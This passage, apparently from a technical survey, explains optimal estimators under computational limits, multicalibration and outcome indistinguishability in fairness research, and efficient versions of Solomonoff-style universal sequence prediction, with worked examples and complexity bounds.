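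Let P be a uniform optimal estimator for this problem. As an earlier section explained, P must also match every rival that receives a constant amount of advice. One such rival outputs a single bit of advice, and it makes no errors when that bit is h(k), so the mean squared error of P is at most some small ε(k). We can then compute h(k) by generating a question of size k, running P on it, and rounding the output to 0 or 1. The rounded output is wrong only if P is off by at least ½, so that its squared error is at least ¼, and this happens with probability at most 4ε(k). So P solves the problem, and if no efficient uniform algorithm can do that, there is no such P.

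Always outputting ½ is not optimal, even when h is unpredictable, because the definition compares errors separately at each size. A program that always outputs 0 has no error at the sizes where h(k) is 0, while the constant ½ has an error of ¼ there. An estimator cannot offset such losses with gains at other sizes. A logical inductor can handle this kind of problem because it takes the questions as a sequence and its guarantees concern long-run averages.

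If the allowed error is negligible, the argument rules out a uniform optimal estimator whenever no efficient algorithm computes h. The weaker fall space of the existence theorems rules out fewer cases. Suppose that the answer h(j) depends only on the question size j, and that a uniform estimator is optimal in the weaker sense. Rounding its outputs gives an algorithm A whose probability of error, multiplied by 1/(k log k) and summed over k, is at most M log log p(j). To compute h(j), choose k at random with probabilities proportional to 1/(k log k), up to a limit of 2^((log p(j))^m), and run A with that k. The weights up to the limit add up to about 0.48m log log p(j), so the average probability of error is at most

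M log log p(j) / (0.48m log log p(j)) = M/(0.48m).

If M is 1, then m = 13 brings this below 1/6. Approximating the random choice of k adds at most another 1/6, so the result is correct with probability at least 2/3. A uniform optimal estimator therefore exists only if a randomised algorithm can compute h in quasi-polynomial time.

### The open question about SampNP

The complete problem for SampNP described in the previous section is to decide whether a random program accepts a random string within a time limit, given some additional input. By Theorem 5.1, this problem has an optimal estimator with logarithmic advice. It is unlikely to have one without advice, because such an estimator would give a randomised quasi-polynomial algorithm for every problem in NP with only one question of each size, and Kosoy and Appel doubt that such algorithms exist.

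In the 2019 revision of their paper, Kosoy and Appel still leave open whether the problem has an optimal estimator with a constant amount of advice. Theorem 5.1 requires more than a constant amount, and the argument against uniform estimators fails if even a single bit of advice is allowed. The answer is trivially yes in Heuristica, one of the five possible worlds that Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995. In Heuristica, some NP problems are hard in the worst case but all of them are easy on average, so an efficient algorithm could solve nearly all the questions without probabilities. Most researchers consider Heuristica unlikely. In the worlds where NP problems are hard on average, an optimal estimator may or may not exist, which would divide Impagliazzo's worlds further.

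### Predicting the next bit of a sequence

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by considering every program that could have produced it, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. No algorithm can compute its predictions, but an earlier version of the search over programs, from 2015, gives a polynomial-time form of Solomonoff induction.

The sampler picks a number n, then a random n-bit program and n random coin tosses, and runs the program for n steps. The first j bits of the output are the question and the next bit is the answer. A random string begins with a particular 10-bit program with probability 2^(−10), so shorter programs get more weight. The search then finds a short program that predicts the next bit nearly as well as any other. Kosoy expected the same estimator to be optimal for any random sequence whose bits take quasi-polynomial time to generate, but had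 not worked out the proof.

The distribution of n has a very long tail. The probability that n is at least i is the smaller of 1 and log log(j + 3)/log log(i + 3). For sequences of 1,000 bits, n is above 10^30 about half the time. A sampler that can run programs for only 10^12 steps misses about 62% of the distribution. The missing share shrinks like 1/log log k. The 2015 version of the theory allowed this rate, but it is too slow for the fall space in Theorems 5.1 and 5.2. The later section on universal prediction describes a different approach, based on time-bounded complexity.

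### Estimators that estimate one another

Neither existence theorem applies when the right answer depends on the estimators themselves, as it does when two players each try to predict the other. Changing one estimator then changes the function that the other has to estimate. *Reflection with optimal predictors* handles such cases by defining a reflective system, which is a collection of problems in which each function takes as input both a question and the programs of all the estimators. A set of estimators is optimal for the system if each one is optimal for the function that results from supplying the programs of the whole set.

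Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" exactly when the estimate for it is below ½. No fixed estimate is right, but choosing the advice at random solves the problem. For example, suppose the available programs can only output multiples of 0.1. With probability 45%, the advice selects a program that outputs 0.4, and otherwise it selects one that outputs 0.5. The answer is then "yes" 45% of the time. Since 0.4 and 0.5 are equally far from 0.45, the two programs do equally well, and no other program does better. With more computing time, programs can produce finer outputs, and the two estimates move closer to ½. A logical inductor's price for a sentence about that same price behaves similarly.

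The main theorem is that every reflective system has an optimal set of estimators if algorithms may receive random advice of logarithmic length. Each random choice of programs determines the functions to be estimated. A fixed-point theorem of Kakutani, Glicksberg and Fan guarantees that some random choice minimises every estimator's error on the functions it produces. Economists use the theorem in a similar way to prove that games have equilibria. The telescoping argument then extends the result to rival programs with polynomially more time. The advice need not be random if there are finitely many estimators and small changes in their outputs cause only small changes in the functions.

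*Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* applies this to games. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action whose effects have the highest expected value. Each player estimates the utility of every available action, given what the other players' programs will do, and picks the action with the highest estimate. The result is close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In this version, no player can gain more than a vanishing amount by switching to a strategy that takes somewhat less computing. Reflective oracles play the same role for agents with unlimited time. They are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle.

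The post also covers players who choose each action with probability proportional to 2^(u/T), where u is the action's estimated utility and T is a temperature. With T = 0.1, an action worth 0.6 is twice as likely as one worth 0.5. These probabilities change gradually with the estimates, so the advice does not need to be random as long as all players have the same limit on computing resources and no player's T shrinks too fast.

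One commenter found the theorems hard to follow and suspected that the players would need computing power exponential in the size of the game. No known polynomial-time algorithm finds approximate Nash equilibria in general games, so the commenter hoped to learn how highly rational players would behave in them. The author replied that the players would not need exponential computing power, because an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds approximate equilibria in quasi-polynomial time. But the theorems fix the number of strategies and address the difficulty of computing the payoffs, so they do not answer the commenter's question about large games.

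## Multicalibration: predictions that pass every efficient test

The errors of a ♯-optimal estimator are uncorrelated with every efficient test. Researchers in algorithmic fairness reached nearly the same condition while working on a different problem. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) considers a lender who uses an algorithm to predict which applicants will repay a loan. If few members of some community repay, the algorithm may give all of them the same low probability and look for good borrowers elsewhere, which is unfair to the members who would have repaid. The paper proposes multicalibration, which requires the predictions to be accurate on every group that a given class of simple computations can pick out.

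The class of groups has to be limited because, once the loans fall due, an auditor can always find a group that did better than predicted, such as everyone who repaid. No lender could have identified that group in advance. But if a short formula in age, income and occupation picks out the good borrowers, the lender could have found them in the data.

### Calibration within groups

Let p(x) be the prediction for a case x drawn from a fixed distribution, and let f(x) be the true probability that the answer is "yes", which is 0 or 1 if x determines the answer. Fix a tolerance α and a class C of tests, where each test c assigns each case x a number c(x) between −1 and 1. To test a group of cases, let c(x) be 1 for cases in the group and 0 for all others.

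- The predictor p is multiaccurate if |E[c(x)(p(x) − f(x))]| ≤ α for every c in C.
- It is calibrated if, among the cases with prediction v, the average of f is within α of v, for every v.
- It is multicalibrated if |E[c(x)(v − f(x)) | p(x) = v]| ≤ α for every c in C and every v.

The details of these definitions vary. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues average over each group's members separately, which protects small groups better, and ignore predictions that very few members receive.

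Suppose a lender gives each of 1,000 applicants a 60% chance of repaying. The applicants who repay are 520 of the 800 in town (65%) and 80 of the 200 in the country (40%). The predictor is calibrated because 600 of the 1,000 repay, but its predictions for country applicants are 20 percentage points too high.

A second lender, with different applicants, gives half of each group 70% and the other half 30%:

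| | Given 70% | Of whom repaid | Given 30% | Of whom repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 400 | 300 | 400 | 100 |
| Country | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| All | 500 | 350 | 500 | 150 |

These predictions are calibrated overall. They are also multiaccurate for the two groups, because the average prediction in each group matches its repayment rate of 50%. But among country applicants, 50% repay regardless of their prediction. Multicalibration rules this out because it requires about 70% of country applicants with a prediction of 70% to repay.

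### Correcting a predictor until it passes

The basic algorithm starts by predicting 50% for everyone. It then looks for a group whose average prediction is wrong by more than α, shifts all the predictions in that group by the difference, and repeats until it finds no such group.

For example, we can run the algorithm on the first lender's applicants with α = 0.05 and two tests, "everyone" and "lives in the country". The overall rate is 60%, so the algorithm raises all predictions to 60%. The country rate is 40%, so it lowers the country predictions to 40%. The average prediction is now 56%, which is within 5 points of the overall rate, so the algorithm stops.

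Although the second correction partly undid the first, the algorithm must eventually stop, because every correction lowers the mean squared distance between p and f. If a group makes up a fraction γ of the population and its predictions are off by δ on average, correcting them lowers this distance by γδ². In the example, the two corrections lower it by 0.01 and 0.008. The distance is at most ¼ at the start, since the initial prediction of 50% is never more than 50 points from the truth. If every group makes up at least a fraction γ of the population, the algorithm makes at most 1/(4γα²) corrections, which is 500 for γ = 0.2 and α = 0.05.

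This makes the predictor multiaccurate. For multicalibration, the algorithm divides the predictions into ranges of width λ and corrects cells. Each cell contains the members of one group whose predictions fall in one range. The algorithm skips any cell with less than a fraction αλ of its group, so a corrected cell can be as small as a fraction αλγ of the population, and the bound on the number of corrections rises to 1/(4γλα³). With λ = 0.05, the bound is 200,000. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues work with estimated averages, which changes only the constants.

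The finished predictor is a list of corrections. If a circuit with s gates can carry out each test, then with λ = α the predictor needs a circuit of order s/(α⁴γ) gates, however complicated f is and however many tests there are. Multicalibration also reduces accuracy very little, if at all, because a lender who already has a good predictor can start from that one, and the corrections will lower its squared error.

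The lender doesn't know f and has to estimate the averages from past loans. For multiaccuracy, the groups are fixed in advance, and the number of loans required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. For multicalibration, the cells depend on earlier corrections, which depend on the same data, so the algorithm could fit chance patterns in the sample. Drawing a new sample for each correction would avoid this but require data on more loans. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead answer the algorithm's queries with methods from differential privacy, which limit how much the answers can depend on any single record.

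Finding a violated test can take much longer than making the correction. The basic algorithm tries every test, which is infeasible if C contains all circuits with 100 gates, for example. The search would be faster with a weak agnostic learner, an algorithm that finds some pattern slightly correlated with the data whenever a test in C is more strongly correlated with it. Conversely, any method of producing multicalibrated predictors yields a weak agnostic learner. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the search therefore takes time at least |C|^t in the worst case, for some constant t > 0.

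### Simulated outcomes

A predictor can also generate outcomes, by tossing for each case x a coin that lands "yes" with probability p(x). In 2021, Dwork, Kim and colleagues, in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, proposed to judge predictors by whether anyone can tell these simulated outcomes from real ones. Let A be a distinguisher, an algorithm that sees a case and an outcome and outputs 0 or 1. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if every A in a given class outputs 1 with nearly the same probability, to within ε, on real and simulated outcomes. The difference between the two probabilities is

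E[(f(x) − p(x)) × (A(x, 1) − A(x, 0))],

because the outcome is "yes" with probability f(x) in one case and p(x) in the other. The distinguisher's advantage is therefore the correlation between the prediction error and the test A(x, 1) − A(x, 0).

Dwork and colleagues define four levels, which they illustrate with a medical board that audits predictions of five-year survival.

1. With no access, the board sees only patients and outcomes. This level is equivalent to multiaccuracy for a closely related class of tests.
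2. With sample access, it also sees the prediction for each patient in the sample. This is equivalent to multicalibration.
3. With oracle access, it can ask for predictions for any other patients, real or invented.
4. With code access, it can read the program that makes the predictions.

If the distinguishers have s gates, a predictor with O(s/ε²) gates is enough for the first two levels. At the third level, a distinguisher that makes q queries contains q copies of the current predictor, so each correction multiplies the predictor's size by about q. There can be O(1/ε²) corrections, so the final size is s × q^O(1/ε²).

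Much of this growth is unavoidable if a standard conjecture about counting cliques is true. A clique is a set of points in a network that are all joined to one another. Counting cliques of size j is easy if you can look up the number of cliques of size j − 1 in other networks. A quick distinguisher can therefore use a predictor's answers for size j − 1 to check its answers for size j. A predictor that passes all such checks has to count the largest cliques correctly, which takes far longer than any of the checks if the conjecture is true. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of algorithms used in court should at least be able to query those algorithms.

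A predictor can pass the tests at any level without being close to the truth. If half the patients are certain to survive and the rest are certain to die, but no efficient algorithm can tell which are which, predicting a 50% chance of survival for everyone passes, just as predicting 50% passes for a hard-core predicate.

### Multicalibration and ♯-optimality

At the sample-access level, the distinguisher sees p(x), so the test can depend on it. For every test S in the class, the condition is

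|E[(p(x) − f(x)) × S(x, p(x))]| ≤ ε.

Kosoy and Appel define ♯-optimality by the same inequality, except that S can be any efficient algorithm and ε is a function in the fall space. The central step in both proofs is to correct the predictions with any test that correlates with the error. Kosoy and Appel use this step to show that no such test exists for an optimal estimator, while the multicalibration algorithm makes the correction and then searches for another test.

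Multicalibration applies to a fixed set of questions and a fixed tolerance, so unlike the theory of optimal estimators, it covers the license-plate bet. Suppose each question is whether a given seven-digit number is prime, and the tests group the numbers by which of 2, 3 and 5 divide them. About 24% of the numbers divisible by none of the three are prime, so a multicalibrated predictor's estimates for these numbers must average about 24%. A predictor that assigns 24% to each of them and 0 to the rest passes the tests, as does one that gives the correct answer for every number.

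Two ♯-optimal estimators cannot differ this much, because their difference is an efficient test. A multicalibrated predictor may be larger than the tests it passes, so the difference between two such predictors may not be one of those tests.

The two theories also differ in how the predictor gets its information. In multicalibration, a predictor such as a lender learns from past outcomes, and f may include real chance. Kosoy and Appel's f is a fixed mathematical function, and their estimator relies on advice or generates its own solved examples. Once the estimator has solved examples, its task is much the same as the lender's.

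The most important difference is the order of the quantifiers. For tests with k^c gates and a tolerance of 1/k^c, there is a multicalibrated predictor with about k^(3c) gates. A larger c requires a larger predictor. A ♯-optimal estimator, by contrast, must have a single polynomial running time and pass the tests for every c, including tests that run longer than it does. Such a test has time to run the estimator on other questions, as an auditor with oracle access can.

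We can cover every c at once by letting the tests grow faster than any polynomial and making the tolerance negligible. Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan translate their results into asymptotic form this way in *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions Through Multicalibration*. With tests of k^(log k) gates and a tolerance of k^(−log k), the predictor has about k^(3 log k) gates, which is quasi-polynomial. If one-way functions exist, no general theorem can reduce this to a polynomial, because Kosoy's 2015 example then gives a problem with no optimal predictor of polynomial size.

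A predictor can nevertheless pass tests much larger than itself if its size may depend on f. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, prove that for every yes-or-no function f of n-bit strings, every power k and every tolerance ε, some predictor of some size s passes all tests of size s^k. For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, s is at most n^(10^300), which is polynomial in n but too large to be practical.

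Such a size exists by the same telescoping argument used for optimal estimators. If the best predictor of size s fails a test of size s^k by more than ε, correcting it gives a predictor of about size s^k whose mean squared error is lower by at least ε². This can happen at most 1/(4ε²) times along the chain n, n^k, n^(k²) and so on, so for some size s in the chain, the best predictor passes every test of size s^k to within ε.

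In 2009, Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan gave arguments that seemed to rule out predictors of this kind. They fixed the predictor's size first and then constructed a function too hard for predictors of that size. In *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) start with the function and then choose the size, which they call a quantifier switch. They use it to describe which properties of an unknown function a small circuit can check from a few random examples. Roughly, these are the properties that depend only on the function's averages over the parts of some easily computed partition.

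### Finding the hard questions

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan's 2009 paper also contains the regularity lemma, which states that every function, however complex, has a simple imitation that a given class of tests cannot distinguish from it. In *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2024), Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan point out that this indistinguishability condition is exactly multiaccuracy, and ask what follows if it is replaced with multicalibration.

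Their main example is Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma. Suppose that every efficient algorithm gets a yes-or-no function wrong on at least a fraction δ of questions. The lemma shows that, even if different algorithms fail on different questions, there is a single set of questions on which no algorithm from a somewhat weaker class does noticeably better than chance. Thomas Holenstein proved that this set can contain a fraction 2δ of all questions. It can't in general be larger, because guessing at random on a fraction 2δ already produces errors on a fraction δ.

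A multicalibrated predictor makes the set easy to find. Among the questions with a prediction of 30%, no test in the class can distinguish the answers from tosses of a coin that lands "yes" 30% of the time. All the questions whose answer is "yes", plus an equal number chosen at random whose answer is "no", make up 60% of these questions, and no test does noticeably better than chance on them. For a prediction of v, this fraction is twice the smaller of v and 1 − v. An algorithm that rounds each prediction to "yes" or "no" is wrong on half that fraction, and its overall error is at least δ by assumption, so the hard sets together contain at least a fraction 2δ of all questions.

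Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan don't need to assume that the function is hard. For any function, each prediction given to enough questions has a hard set, which is empty if the prediction is 0 or 1. For a hard-core predicate, the prediction is 50% everywhere and the hard set contains every question.

Marcussen and colleagues use multicalibration to study how many samples it takes to tell two distributions apart. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability ½ + ε takes about 1/ε² tosses. For two complicated distributions, an efficient observer can need many more samples than one with unlimited time. They show how to replace the distributions with two others that efficient tests cannot tell from the originals, and that differ from each other only in how often each prediction occurs. Up to a constant factor, an observer with unlimited time needs as many samples to tell the new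 pair apart as an efficient observer needs for the original pair.

Full multicalibration takes a lot of computation, so later work has looked for conditions that take less. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) studies predictors that are multiaccurate and calibrated over the whole population, like the second lender's. The rounding argument for the size of the hard set uses only overall calibration, and a weighted form of multiaccuracy is enough to make the set hard. This lowers the number of tests the predictor must run from order 1/(ε¹²δ⁶) to order 1/(ε²δ²), where ε is the advantage over chance allowed on the hard set. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the number falls from 10¹⁸ to 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

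Multiaccuracy alone is much weaker. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* describes a case in which one of the tests agrees with the right answer 75% of the time. In that case, the answer is "yes" half the time whatever the multiaccurate predictor outputs, so nothing computed from its predictions does better than a coin toss. If the predictor is also calibrated, rounding its predictions gives the right answer about as often as the best test in the class.

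### Questions that arrive one at a time

The online version has T rounds. In each round, the forecaster sees some information, announces a probability, and then learns the outcome. There is no fixed distribution, and an adversary may choose both the information and the outcomes. The usual measure of a group's error sums prediction minus outcome separately for each probability, over the rounds in which the group's members received that probability, and then adds the absolute values of these sums. The multicalibration error is the largest such total for any group.

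Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has some error because of chance. Suppose a million rounds cycle through 100 different true probabilities between ¼ and ¾. A forecaster who announces the true probability in every round uses each value 10,000 times, and the number of "yes" outcomes for each value typically differs from its expected value by about 40, for a total error of about 4,000. Rounding to fewer values would reduce the effect of chance but make the predictions less accurate. With m values over T rounds, the errors from chance are of order √(mT) and those from rounding are at most of order T/m. The two balance when m is about T^(1/3), which gives a total error of order T^(2/3).

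A forecaster can slightly reduce its ordinary calibration error by reporting probabilities it doesn't believe. Suppose it has said 50% on 10,000 rounds and "yes" has come up 4,960 times, 40 fewer than predicted. If it then says 50% on 400 rounds where the true probability is 60%, "yes" will come up 40 more times than predicted on average, which cancels the deficit. The best possible error for ordinary calibration over T rounds lies somewhere between T^0.54389 and slightly below T^(2/3).

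*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that three groups are enough to defeat this strategy. In the hard case, the forecaster is told the true probability on every round. The first group contains the rounds where the prediction is too high by more than a small margin, the second contains those where it is too low by more than that margin, and the third contains the rest. The 400 dishonest rounds now belong to the second group, so they no longer cancel the deficit in the third, and they add an error of 40 to the second. Deviations within the margin can cancel only a small part of the error. Every forecaster therefore has an expected error of order T^(2/3) on at least one group, and existing algorithms achieve this up to logarithmic factors.

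These groups depend on the prediction. If the number of groups is fixed and they depend only on information given before the prediction, the forecaster can run a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of groups, so multicalibration is no harder than ordinary calibration. When the number of groups is of order (log T)³, the T^(2/3) bound applies again, up to logarithmic factors.

Farina and Perdomo's *Defensive Generation* (2026) gives an efficient online algorithm that achieves outcome indistinguishability for infinite classes of tests. Its total error over T rounds is of order √T, or 1/√T per round. Ignoring constants, that is 0.001 per round over a million rounds, compared with 0.01 for a total error of order T^(2/3). The algorithm is a form of defensive forecasting, which the section on logical induction described.

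This is consistent with the lower bound because the two results measure error differently. Farina and Perdomo multiply each prediction error by the value of a fixed test, add up the products, and then take the absolute value, so an excess at a prediction of 50% can cancel a deficit at 51%. The measure in the lower bound takes the absolute value separately for each predicted probability. This is equivalent to using a test that is 1 at predictions that turn out to be too high and −1 at those that turn out to be too low, which can change sign many times between nearby predictions.

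Farina and Perdomo's bound is proportional to the norm of the test, which measures the test's size and, for typical classes, how sharply it varies. In the simplest class that contains every pattern of signs on m prediction values, each pattern has a norm of √m. The bound is then √m × √T, or T^(2/3) when m = T^(1/3).

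## Efficient universal prediction of sequences

In universal prediction, an unknown program, which may toss coins, generates a sequence, and a single predictor must come close to the true probabilities of the next symbol whatever the program is. A multicalibrated forecaster, by contrast, can pass all its tests with probabilities that are far from the true ones. Ray Solomonoff showed in 1964 how to do universal prediction with unlimited computation. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, study when a polynomial-time algorithm can do it.

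### Solomonoff's predictor

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Solomonoff's predictor gives each string x the weight 2^(−K(x)). For each possible next symbol, it adds up the weights of the strings that begin with the data followed by that symbol, and it assigns probabilities in proportion to these totals. If a 20-bit program and a 25-bit program both fit the data but disagree about the next bit, the shorter one has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight, and its prediction gets a probability of about 97%.

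Suppose the true program has s bits and generates x with probability μ(x). A random program has about a 2^(−s) chance of being the true one, so Solomonoff's distribution M gives x a probability of at least 2^(−s) × μ(x), up to a constant factor. Hence log₂(μ(x)/M(x)) is at most about s. The average of this logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a sum of terms that each compare the true and predicted probabilities for one round. The predictor's errors therefore add up to at most about s bits, however long the sequence is.

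With s = 1,000 and a million rounds, the average is 0.001 bits per round, so at most a tenth of the rounds can have more than 0.01 bits. In the other rounds, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in probability to √(0.35 × 0.01), or about 0.06. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* instead uses the expected squared errors, which for sequences of bits add up to at most about 350 for a 1,000-bit program.

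No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K. If one could, a program of a few thousand bits could search through all strings until it found one with a complexity of at least a million bits, and print it. But by definition, no program that short can print such a string. Solomonoff knew this and suggested counting only programs that finish within a time limit. Such a limit also excludes some sequences that no short program can predict. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that such sequences exist, but that they are extremely hard to compute. Every sequence that a program can compute in a reasonable time has a predictor with a short program, though that predictor may be very slow.

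### The definition, and how one-way functions defeat it

In Hirahara and Nanashima's definition, an unknown randomised machine with an s-bit description generates m symbols of n bits each in at most t steps. In each round, the predictor sees the earlier symbols and outputs a guess, which may be random. It succeeds in that round if the distribution of its guess is within ε of the true distribution of the next symbol in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions. For example, if the machine tosses a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and ε is 0.1, the predictor must guess heads between 60% and 80% of the time.

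The predictor solves the problem if, for every such machine, it succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ in a randomly chosen round. It must do so whenever m is at least some number σ, called the round complexity, which can depend on s, n, ε and δ but not on t.

The predictor here has to approach the truth for every program. This is more demanding than Kosoy's 2015 version of Solomonoff induction, in which the estimator only has to do as well as other efficient estimators, on average over random programs.

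If one-way functions exist, no efficient predictor can be close to the true probabilities in most rounds for every sequence that a short machine generates. For example, a pseudorandom generator could stretch a 900-bit seed into a million bits, and a 1,000-bit machine could contain the generator and one particular seed. The machine's output is fully determined, so the true probability of each bit is 0 or 1. For most seeds, an efficient predictor can't do noticeably better than assigning each bit probability ½, so its predictions are far from the true probabilities in most rounds. Solomonoff's predictor has no time limit and would in effect work out the seed.

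### Measuring compressibility

Hirahara and Nanashima therefore need an assumption that rules out one-way functions. The assumption concerns the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity Kᵗ(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Running every short program for t steps computes Kᵗ(x) but takes exponential time. Checking a proposed program is quick, so the question "is Kᵗ(x) at most s?" is in NP. *On the Complexity of Learning Minimum Time-Bounded Turing Machines* describes the problem as apparently between P and NP, and nobody knows whether it is NP-complete.

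The assumption is that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can take any string x of length n and any t and, with high probability, output a number between

K(x) and Kᵗ(x) + O(log n).

These limits can be far apart. If the shortest program for x has 1,000 bits but runs for a very long time, and the shortest fast one has 500,000 bits, any number in between is acceptable. So the algorithm doesn't have to detect patterns that only slow programs can produce.

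It would, however, break every pseudorandom generator. It must output a number not much above 1,000 for a million pseudorandom bits generated from a 900-bit seed, because a short, fast program prints them. For a million coin tosses, it must nearly always output a number close to a million, because hardly any strings have a program much shorter than themselves. Checking whether the output is below 500,000 would therefore distinguish the pseudorandom bits from the coin tosses.

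The assumption holds if NP is easy on average, as in Impagliazzo's Heuristica, with algorithms that report failure on the few instances they can't solve. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey by Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), describes the converse as open. Anyone who believes secure cryptography exists should expect the assumption to be false. If it is false, the theorems describe what an efficient test for compressibility would make possible, but they don't provide a predictor that anyone can run.

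### The number of rounds

Under this assumption, Theorem 2.1 gives a universal predictor whose running time is polynomial in t. Theorem 2.2 gives one that needs far fewer rounds, but it must know the total number of rounds in advance, and its running time has 1/δ in the exponent. For s = 1,000, ε = δ = 0.1 and one-bit symbols, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

| | Rounds | Value | Running time |
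|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2.1 | s × n²/(ε⁶δ⁵) | 10¹⁴ | polynomial in t |
| Theorem 2.2 | s/(ε²δ) | 10⁶ | about t¹⁰ |
| Lower bound | s/ε² + s/δ | 1.1 × 10⁵ | unlimited |

With constants included, the proof of Theorem 2.2 requires at least 17 times the number shown. The machine also takes at least one step per symbol, so t is at least a million and t¹⁰ is at least 10⁶⁰.

The lower bound applies even to predictors with unlimited time. The term s/δ comes from a machine that stores s/2 bits and prints them first. For any predictor, some choice of these bits always contradicts its more likely guess, so it is off by at least ½ in each of the first s/2 rounds. With s = 1,000, that is 500 failures, so at least 5,000 rounds are needed to keep failures to a tenth of the rounds. The term s/ε² comes from a classification task. Roughly, s stored bits can set the direction of bias for each of about s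 coins, and detecting a bias of size ε takes about 1/ε² tosses.

For fixed δ, the round complexity in Theorem 2.2 is therefore optimal up to a constant. Goldberg and colleagues list as an open problem whether a predictor could achieve nearly this number of rounds in time polynomial in all the parameters, including 1/δ.

The predictors also apply when the symbols are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The task is then to build a sampler that imitates the distribution. Hirahara and Nanashima show that this can be done efficiently if NP is easy on average, which was not known before. Their algorithm uses on the order of (s/ε²) × log(1/δ) samples. It builds several samplers, each probably good, and picks one from the largest group that agree with one another.

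### Giving the past to the program

One could try to make Solomonoff's method efficient by running random programs for t steps and keeping those whose output begins with the data so far. After 1,000 coin tosses, only about one program in 2^1000 would pass. Hirahara and Nanashima had a better algorithm in 2023, which assumes that one-way functions don't exist. Its running time is exponential in the computational depth of the data,

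qᵗ(x) − K(x),

where 2^(−qᵗ(x)) is the probability that a random program prints x within t steps. Coin tosses are shallow, because their shortest description is simply a copy of them. Deep strings have a short description that fast programs can't exploit. The output of an s-bit machine can have a depth of order s, which brings back running times like 2^1000.

The new algorithm divides the sequence into blocks y₁, y₂, …, y_b. It gives each random program all the completed blocks as free input, and only the current, unfinished block has to match the program's output. This makes the search easier, but it could make the predictions worse, because the program now has to account for each block separately. The chain rule limits this loss. Write qᵗ(y | z) for the cost of y to programs that receive z. Under the assumption,

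q(y₁) + q(y₂ | y₁) + … + q(y_b | y₁, …, y_(b−1)) ≤ qᵗ(y₁, …, y_b) + b × O(log t),

where the programs on the left may take polynomially longer than t. So describing the blocks one at a time costs only about log t extra bits per block.

Pseudorandom sequences would violate this rule. A description of the whole sequence is only slightly longer than its seed, but a fast program can't recover the seed from the earlier blocks, so it needs additional information to produce each new block.

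Earlier proofs covered two blocks. Extending them directly to b blocks adds b² × log t bits, because handling each block requires the bit counts of the earlier blocks as additional input. Hirahara and Nanashima instead give an algorithm that estimates how many bits each block needs from that block and those before it. With 20 blocks and log₂ t = 50, this reduces the number of extra bits from 20,000 to 1,000.

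With these numbers and constants set to one, the proof gets a million rounds from s/log t = 20 blocks of (log t)/(ε²δ) = 50,000 symbols each. The predictions' total divergence from the truth is at most 2,000 bits, with 1,000 for the machine's description and 1,000 for the chain rule. That averages to at most 0.002 bits per round, so at most a tenth of the rounds have more than 0.02 bits. In the rest, the predictions are within √(0.35 × 0.02), or about 0.08, of the truth.

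The sequence's total depth is also divided among the blocks. This total is of order s, since an efficient machine can't produce a very deep string from a short description. The average depth per block is therefore of order log t. All but a fraction δ of the blocks have a depth of at most about (log t)/δ, and a search exponential in that depth takes time t^(1/δ).

### Boosting the confidence

Theorem 2.1 removes 1/δ from the exponent by requiring less of each block. At least three quarters of the blocks are good, meaning that their depth is only of order log t, and the predictor can handle these in polynomial time. Merging each run of consecutive good blocks into one roughly halves the number of blocks. The merged sequence is hardly deeper than the original, so three quarters of the new blocks are again good, and the merging can be repeated. Four rounds leave about a sixteenth of the original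 number of blocks, which is enough for δ = 0.1 because more than 90% of the original blocks were good in at least one round.

The algorithm runs one predictor for each round of merging and mixes their predictions. A mixture of four predictors gives any block at least a quarter of the probability that the best of them does, so its log loss on the block is at most two bits higher than the best predictor's.

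To decide which blocks to merge, the algorithm must identify the good ones, but depth involves K, which no algorithm can compute. So it compares the number of bits its own predictions assign to a block with the estimate from the chain rule, and treats the block as good if the first number is not noticeably larger.

### Prediction and compression without the assumption

Theorem 2.3 needs no unproved assumption. It characterises the random sequences whose next bit an efficient algorithm can predict to any constant accuracy. They are those that are prequentially compressible (from "predictive" and "sequential"). To compress a sequence in this way, one encodes it block by block, using the earlier blocks to shorten the code for the next. A distribution over N-bit sequences is prequentially compressible to within ε if the expected total cost of the blocks to fast programs is at most

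H + εN,

where H is the entropy, roughly the shortest average code length that anyone with unlimited time could achieve.

A million fair coin tosses qualify because their entropy is already a million bits, so no code can shorten them. The correct prediction is a probability of ½ for heads on each toss. A million pseudorandom bits generated from a random 900-bit seed don't qualify, because their entropy is at most 900 bits but fast programs need close to a million bits to encode them.

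The theorem also provides a predictor, which divides the past into blocks of constant length and runs random programs on the completed blocks until one program's output begins with the current partial block. It then returns the next bit of that output. If some efficient algorithm can predict the sequence to within ε in all but a fraction ε of the rounds, for every constant ε, then so can this predictor. Strictly, the predictor is a family of algorithms, because the time allowed for each program is a power of the length of the past, and the right power depends on the sequence.

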